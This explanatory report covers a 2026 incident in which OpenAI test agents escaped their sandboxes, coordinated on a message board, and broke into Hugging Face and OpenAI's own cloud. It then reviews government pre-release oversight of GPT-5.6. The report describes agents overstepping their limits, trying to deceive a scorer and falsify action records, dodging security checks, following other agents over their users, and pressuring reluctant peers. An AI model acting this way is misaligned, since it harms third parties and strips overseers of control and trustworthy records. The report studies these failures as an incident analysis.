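Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research studied the agents' records and estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on IM1 and about 5% on Sol (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). With roughly 700 attackers, that would be about 35 Sol agents.

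Sol made up a larger share of the agents that used the message board, 122 of the 1,196 in the investigators' main set of transcripts. This could mean that Sol agents were less likely to join the attack once they found the board. The two models' agents may also have arrived at different times, but the investigators did not test this explanation.

Although Sol's share of the attack was small, its agents took data without permission. They ran on the same model that OpenAI was selling, but without its usual safeguards.

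### From the first warnings to the break-in

The problem began in training, two months before the attack. OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. Many sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software packages.

On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not access. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, more agents found such notes and started leaving their own.

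By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

A second warning came a month later. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package service, and the next day a security tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the employees on call decided the test did not need to stop.

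On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked the package service offline. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and found that agents had taken over the service. It rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They treated the event as a security flaw to repair, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

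By 8 July, agents had escaped the closed test environment through previously unknown flaws and were back online. That evening, an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new message board by asking for help.

On 9 July, the day GPT-5.6 was released to the public, agents broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and later used it as a base for the attack. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face logins left exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents.

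The break-in at Hugging Face began early on Saturday, 11 July. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on its servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one server to high-level access across several clusters.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. The investigators think an outside process ended the agents' runs, but do not know which one. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

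On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The same day, a second unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the package service.

### Did the FBI alert OpenAI?

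Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had notified law enforcement. It knew an AI system was responsible but not which one. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity in its package service. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because the attacker had used them, and had seen the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

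Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, citing Reuters, reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI discovered what its agents had done. This fits both companies' accounts. Some retellings went further and claimed that a call from the FBI alerted OpenAI.

OpenAI mentions no such call in its reports. It credits the discovery to the 19 July alert and the exchange with Hugging Face. OpenAI has an interest in being seen to have found the problem itself, and the omission does not rule out a call. But the evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the FBI heard about the attack before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

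In either case, OpenAI was late. Its alert, which concerned activity on its own systems, came six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity "internally", but it did not mention the delay.

### How large was the attack?

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 7 July. About 1,200 of them found the new message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, and more than 90% of them took part in it.

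*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company's own reconstruction, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent about two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face's systems.

The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had written them.

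The agents often cooperated clumsily. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and took their silence as consent.

### Why did the agents attack?

#### Tasks with no solution

The test had 898 tasks, slightly more than the version in OpenAI's July system card. Before the attack, 198 of the tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

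ExploitGym's creators estimate that even more of the tasks, about 30% to 40%, are impossible to solve with the flaw the agent is supposed to use. Both figures could be right, because a model can sometimes get the correct answer another way.

The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI let some of them reason far more than its products allow, to measure the most they could achieve. Agents that reasoned more were also more likely to find and use the message board.

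#### Rewards for cheating

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the behavior it later saw in the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a specific time, but its tools couldn't set one, so it took control of the machine and changed the time.

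OpenAI found similar behavior when it reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to IM1. Agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and serious cases of unauthorized communication had also increased. OpenAI thinks this habit grew out of training in which agents were supposed to cooperate through an official tool.

#### Goals from other agents

Once on the board, agents adopted one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not asked for it. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

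Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test by running experiments that could ruin their work, because the results might help others cheat. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers and pressured those who hesitated.

A few agents refused to take part. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and left. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had suggested it obeyed. But ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried.

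#### Safeguards that were switched off

Besides the cybersecurity filters, OpenAI had left out protections against agents overstepping, including auto-review and the instructions it gives models in its products.

In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make models over 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym. Auto-review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

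OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests either. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitors with the attack in mind, so this does not show how well they would catch something unfamiliar. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and on 27 June they let the test continue.

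### Were the agents stealing the answers?

Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face already had the answers to their test, so the usual explanation that they did it to steal those answers is incomplete.

Within hours of starting the new message board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret answer, or flag, for any ExploitGym task without solving it. But they had read the benchmark's research paper and so believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. They expected to fail if they had not used the intended flaw.

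The agents therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. They looked for clues at Hugging Face, such as records of earlier test runs. The investigators told Forlini that this was the main reason for the attack (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 also sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts. For about 60, the main motive was to understand or get access to the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. The investigators had little time to check these labels, but the results suggest that stealing answers was a real motive for a minority.

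The agents did not need to make this effort to pass. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the flag, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

#### Tampering with the records

The same mistaken belief led agents to try to falsify the records of their own actions. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in doing this, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries the investigators found were all small tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

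Forlini calls the attack an elaborate cover-up. This is accurate in the sense that the agents aimed to hide their cheating from the scorer. They also often tried to avoid automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents aimed to deceive people.

OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but the investigators found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a separate record. The discrepancy matters because a company that relies on monitoring needs a record that its agents cannot change.

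### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face detected the attack with help from AI that sorts through security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which it said took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this analysis, which required submitting real attack commands. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

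Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber.

### Limits of the outside investigation

The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and they estimate that they saw a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. This access makes their account of the attack fairly well supported.

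The investigation's scope was much narrower than the incident. It formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators agreed not to examine how the behavior arose in training, how OpenAI handled the incident or whether its planned fixes would work. The scope also excluded the May warning and the break-in to OpenAI's own cloud. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI for information about these matters.

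OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report, and it allowed them to quote only thirty pieces of raw reasoning. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

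Another limitation is that the three investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the evidence, because there was far too much for them to read themselves. Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents it was studying. Because Sol agents had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose, though they saw no specific case of this.

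Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. The investigators, who saw the instructions, reported that they clearly told each agent to use only the intended flaw. The attack therefore did not result from agents following a careless instruction too literally.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of IM1 by 25 July and locked away its weights. It disabled ExploitGym and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Some research was slowly resuming by 26 August, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios reported that the company had also delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra.

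The new rule requires monitoring of capable models during training and testing. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff correctly identified what the agents were doing but let them continue.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It wants to reward agents for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, and to teach them not to trust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

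Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to ask for more details about the attack, according to CyberScoop. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena on 24 August.

### What does the attack show?

Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models were just completing a task and had not known they were hacking. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

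Carreira's point about motive holds up, since no one has found evidence that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. But the transcripts released in August contradict the idea that they did not know what they were doing, because many agents wrote that the attack was unauthorized or outside their task and then carried on. An agent that knowingly ignores a limit is harder to fix than one that misunderstands it, because clearer instructions may not be enough.

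OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" about losing control of AI agents, but described it as an outlier that required several unlikely conditions at once. Some of those conditions are fairly ordinary, since training tasks are sometimes broken and companies want agents that keep working for a long time. The attack was unusual in scale, but it was not the only case of agents breaking out of tests. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI separately disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners.

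IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more emphasis on OpenAI's monitoring and management. The evidence for this is strong, because OpenAI had warnings in May, June and early July and could have stopped the tests each time. A faster response would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have removed the tendency to cheat and break into systems that the models had developed during training.

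People who defend computer networks mainly worry that criminals could do the same thing deliberately. Sources told Bloomberg that the models had done in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents like these and other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew a different lesson, saying that AI safety required openness and "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company's experience supports him, since GLM-5.2, an open model, worked when commercial ones refused. But attackers can download the same model, and no provider can monitor how attackers or defenders use it.

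## Did the government review make the release safer, and did it become the rule?

The review probably made GPT-5.6 somewhat safer to release, mainly because outside testers had almost two more weeks to attack the safeguards before the public got access. There is no public evidence that the US government's own tests found a problem. Parts of the process have lasted, including early government access and secrecy about the rules. It is unclear whether officials have approved the first customers of any later OpenAI model.

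### Why hold a finished model back?

Roytburg and Nolan describe the government's aim as keeping advanced hacking abilities away from criminals and hostile states. Restricting access at first helps because safeguards can fail in ways their designers did not expect. If a tester finds a universal jailbreak while 20 organizations have access, the developer can repair it before a criminal uses it.

OpenAI made a similar argument in its June announcement, writing that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used" and giving this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. It also wanted the preview to show whether honest users could still get their work done. OpenAI objected to government control over access but had little objection to starting with a small release.

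A second argument is that defenders get a head start. The June executive order lets the government and the developer choose trusted partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Thirteen days is long enough to find and repair some serious flaws. In one of Irregular's tests, developers needed about four days to release a fix they had already written. But neither OpenAI nor the government has published what the preview partners found or repaired, so outsiders can't tell whether the head start was useful.

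The review that Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted was also a check on a company that rates the products it sells. Government testers have no product to sell, but their check does little for public confidence if the results stay secret.

### Objections to the review

#### Defenders and allies had to wait

OpenAI made the best-known objection, writing that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default" and arguing that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI said it had agreed to the process because this was the best way to make GPT-5.6 widely available within weeks, and because it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

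Supporters of the review can reply that the delay lasted only 13 days and that defenders had other tools in the meantime. GPT-5.5 was on general sale, and OpenAI had updated its specialized security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, four days before the preview. This is a good answer for such a short delay, but it would be weaker if every new model were delayed for months, or if attackers already had an equally capable model without restrictions.

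#### Nobody published the criteria

Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that a system without published criteria or appeals lets the government decide which companies reach the market. The June order did not solve this problem. It contains no criteria for selecting trusted partners, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

The usual argument for secrecy is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a published hacking test could help attackers or help developers train their models to pass. But it does not explain why a hospital or a software company could not learn what would qualify it for access. Nor has anyone publicly explained why far more organizations could use Mythos 5 than GPT-5.6 when the preview began.

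#### Licensing without a law

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning its existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the system an "informal" licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency".

Ball's description fits GPT-5.6 better than Iwry's does. The government used an existing legal power, export control, against Anthropic, but it is not known to have used any against OpenAI.

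The administration says the process is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, another law firm's analysis, quotes the order's clause disclaiming mandatory licensing. This answers the legal objection but not the practical one, since OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's models offline. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary "with mandatory implications". The firm also stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, decides which models the framework covers.

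A statute could settle who decides, what standard they apply and what right of appeal there is. AI safety bills were before Congress in the fall, but in early December the process still depended on an executive order and companies' promises.

### What changed between 26 June and 9 July?

OpenAI published one system card when the preview began and another at the public launch. Much of their text is identical, so the differences are easy to find. The table compares the final card with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Recall is the share of dangerous examples that OpenAI's monitor caught.

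| Subject | Preview card, 26 June | Final card, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| The US government's request | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| What OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for | "The preview period" | General availability |
| Risk ratings | High in cybersecurity and biology, below High in self-improvement | The same |
| UK AISI's findings | None | Results on hacking, sabotage, monitoring and jailbreaks |
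| Private firms' attacks on the safeguards | No details | Four firms, starting 3 June |
| Cybersecurity recall, users' prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Cybersecurity recall, model's answers | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Cybersecurity recall, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Biology recall, overall | 94.8% | 94.8% |

The capability scores in the text of the first card did not change either, so the review did not change how dangerous OpenAI thought the models were. OpenAI did change its judgment of the safeguards.

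The monitor's figures do not show a clear improvement. It caught more of the dangerous prompts in July but fewer of the dangerous answers, and its overall recall fell by one percentage point. OpenAI did not explain the change, and a difference this small may not be meaningful. The monitor is only one layer of the safeguards, which could have become stronger overall.

The final card's main points include a new claim that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of OpenAI's earlier models. That comparison does not show how much OpenAI tightened Sol's safeguards during the preview.

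OpenAI also narrowed one of its claims. In the preview card's discussion of its cybersecurity policy, it wrote that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them "in real attacks". By July, it had changed that passage to say they were better at this than at carrying out reliable, autonomous attacks on hardened targets. The new wording is easier to defend, because UK AISI had found that Sol could take over a weakly protected simulated network. However, OpenAI left the broader claim in the card's introduction.

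#### How much was the government's doing?

Much of the safety work had started before the government asked for a limited release on 24 June. The preview card already reported OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks and the fixes that followed. The four private firms had been working for three weeks.

But the delay let some of that work finish. The private firms' testing lasted more than a month, so it must have continued into July. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the public would have had the model while the firms were still looking for weaknesses. OpenAI might have staged the release anyway, though, so the extra time can't be attributed entirely to the government.

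The most worrying new findings came from the British government. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, and OpenAI worked on fixes before the launch. The final card contains no results from CAISI, the American body that tested GPT-5.6 during the preview.

Two other additions appear only in the final card: extra limits on high-risk entities and jurisdictions, and stronger account security that individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber must use. Either could be among the "many changes" Altman mentioned, but OpenAI has not linked them to the government.

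### The review missed the danger inside OpenAI

While officials were deciding whether to allow the public release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI was losing control of agents in its own tests. On 5 July it found that agents had taken over an internal software service. It resumed the tests on 7 July, the day news of the government's approval came out. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began two days after the public launch.

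No known part of the review would have covered this. The executive order deals with a model's hacking ability and access to it before release. It contains no known rules for isolating agents, monitoring them or reporting an escape. The main attacker, IM1, was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a review tied to releases had no obvious reason to include it.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) lists cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements that the framework should contain. These would apply when the government has access to a company's model, so they are apparently meant to protect the model during that access. They would not require the company to run its own tests safely.

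Officials may have asked about internal testing in private, but neither the government nor OpenAI has said whether officials knew about the takeover of the software service. Asking directly might not have helped, because the OpenAI staff leading the response did not yet understand what the agents were doing. Delaying the public launch would not have stopped the attack, because the agents were running inside the company with the public version's cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

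The review looked for ways that outsiders might misuse a finished product, but the most serious known incident involving Sol began in a test that no outsider had access to. This limits what the review can be credited with.

#### Did the attack change policy?

State attorneys general responded in August with formal demands for information from OpenAI.

The White House finished its framework for testing models' hacking ability at the start of August, "weeks after rogue agents breached companies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The order had set the 1 August deadline in June, well before the attack, so the timing is not evidence that the framework was a response to it. The administration could have added something about internal testing in the last few days, but it has not released the text.

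OpenAI's own response is easier to see. The GPT-6 Astra system card has a section on the model's internal deployment, which neither GPT-5.6 card had, and another on unintended communication between agents. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would go beyond its permitted target when given a difficult or impossible task. Without its production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

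The result for Sol is alarming because the test recreated the conditions of the attack and Sol overstepped in almost half the cases. Astra's perfect score is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the attack and knew what behavior to test for. UK AISI later found that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations, which is less reassuring.

### A framework nobody can read

Under the June order, a standing procedure was to replace the improvised one OpenAI had gone through. An official said in August that the new procedure was ready, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

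Axios reported, based on the order, that the framework should set confidentiality and intellectual property rules for the government's early access period and specify which trusted partners also get early access.

The test of hacking ability and the threshold for deciding which models are covered are both classified. Officials share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". But the order does not classify the framework itself, so the administration appears to have chosen to keep it private.

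The White House framework was still private on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*, and it remained private in mid-October. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covers and who has access to the framework.

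Conner also asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters for safety because UK AISI produced some of the most useful findings about GPT-5.6. The contents list of Astra's system card, dated 3 September, offers some reassurance because it includes UK AISI evaluations. The institute evidently still had pre-release access to an OpenAI model a month after the White House finished the framework.

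### How did later models come out?

GPT-6 Astra was a harder case than GPT-5.6 because OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused the model about a month before its release because it triggered safety protocols.

OpenAI again released its model gradually, starting on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). A limited set of organizations got Astra first. OpenAI planned to give it to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers and to developers "over the coming days".

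So OpenAI planned a shorter restricted period for Astra than GPT-5.6 had gone through, even though Astra was the more dangerous model. The government may have had access to Astra for weeks beforehand, as the order envisages. OpenAI may also have learned enough from the GPT-5.6 preview to move faster. In June, OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6's initial release because the government had asked it to. It gave no such reason when it announced Astra's rollout, and it is unclear whether officials had any say in which organizations got access first.

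Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, with no public sign of the export controls that had taken Fable 5 off the market in June. The Commerce Department had kept the right to reimpose those controls, so Anthropic still had a strong reason to cooperate. Later releases from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show how voluntary the process is, because a company will behave much the same whether it is happy to take part or expects trouble if it refuses.

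### From testing models to auditing companies

On 29 September, President Trump hosted the major American AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed it. The accord uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter).

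*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In the GPT-5.6 review in June, the government examined one product and had a say in who could use it, whereas the accord covers how a company manages its models at all times, including those it never sells. On paper, the accord comes much closer to addressing the failures behind the Hugging Face attack, where staff saw warnings and let the tests continue.

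The companies did not have firm dates until 3 December, when they met the chairs of the administration's AI task force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports that they agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the "nonbinding" accord:

- Internal safety teams and outside auditors should be in place by 31 December.
- Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

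The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names the six companies at the meeting, listing SpaceX in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates for boards and control standards.

Auditors could have made a difference in July if they had been able to see security alerts and question the decision to restart the tests. Whether the new auditors can do that will depend on their access, their independence from the companies that hire them, and their freedom to publish what they find. Companies have promised to meet the accord's deadlines but are not legally bound to.

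### Which parts of the GPT-5.6 process survived?

The government kept the parts of the review that gave it information about new models. It still formally has a role in choosing customers, the part OpenAI disliked most.

| Feature of the GPT-5.6 process | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government access before release | Now part of a standing framework, for up to 30 days |
| Government tests of hacking ability | Continued, with a classified test and threshold |
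| A small group of first users | Used again for GPT-6 Astra, with a wider release planned within days |
| Officials helping to choose those users | Allowed by the June order; unclear whether it happened with Astra |
| A public launch that waits for a green light | Unclear for later models |
| Unpublished rules | Continued at least until mid-October |
| Voluntary participation | Continued, and extended to internal controls and audits by the accord |

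The review of GPT-5.6 therefore became a precedent more than a rule. OpenAI got the framework it had asked for in June, but without its text, customers who were refused early access to the next model would know no more about why than customers who were refused early access to GPT-5.6.
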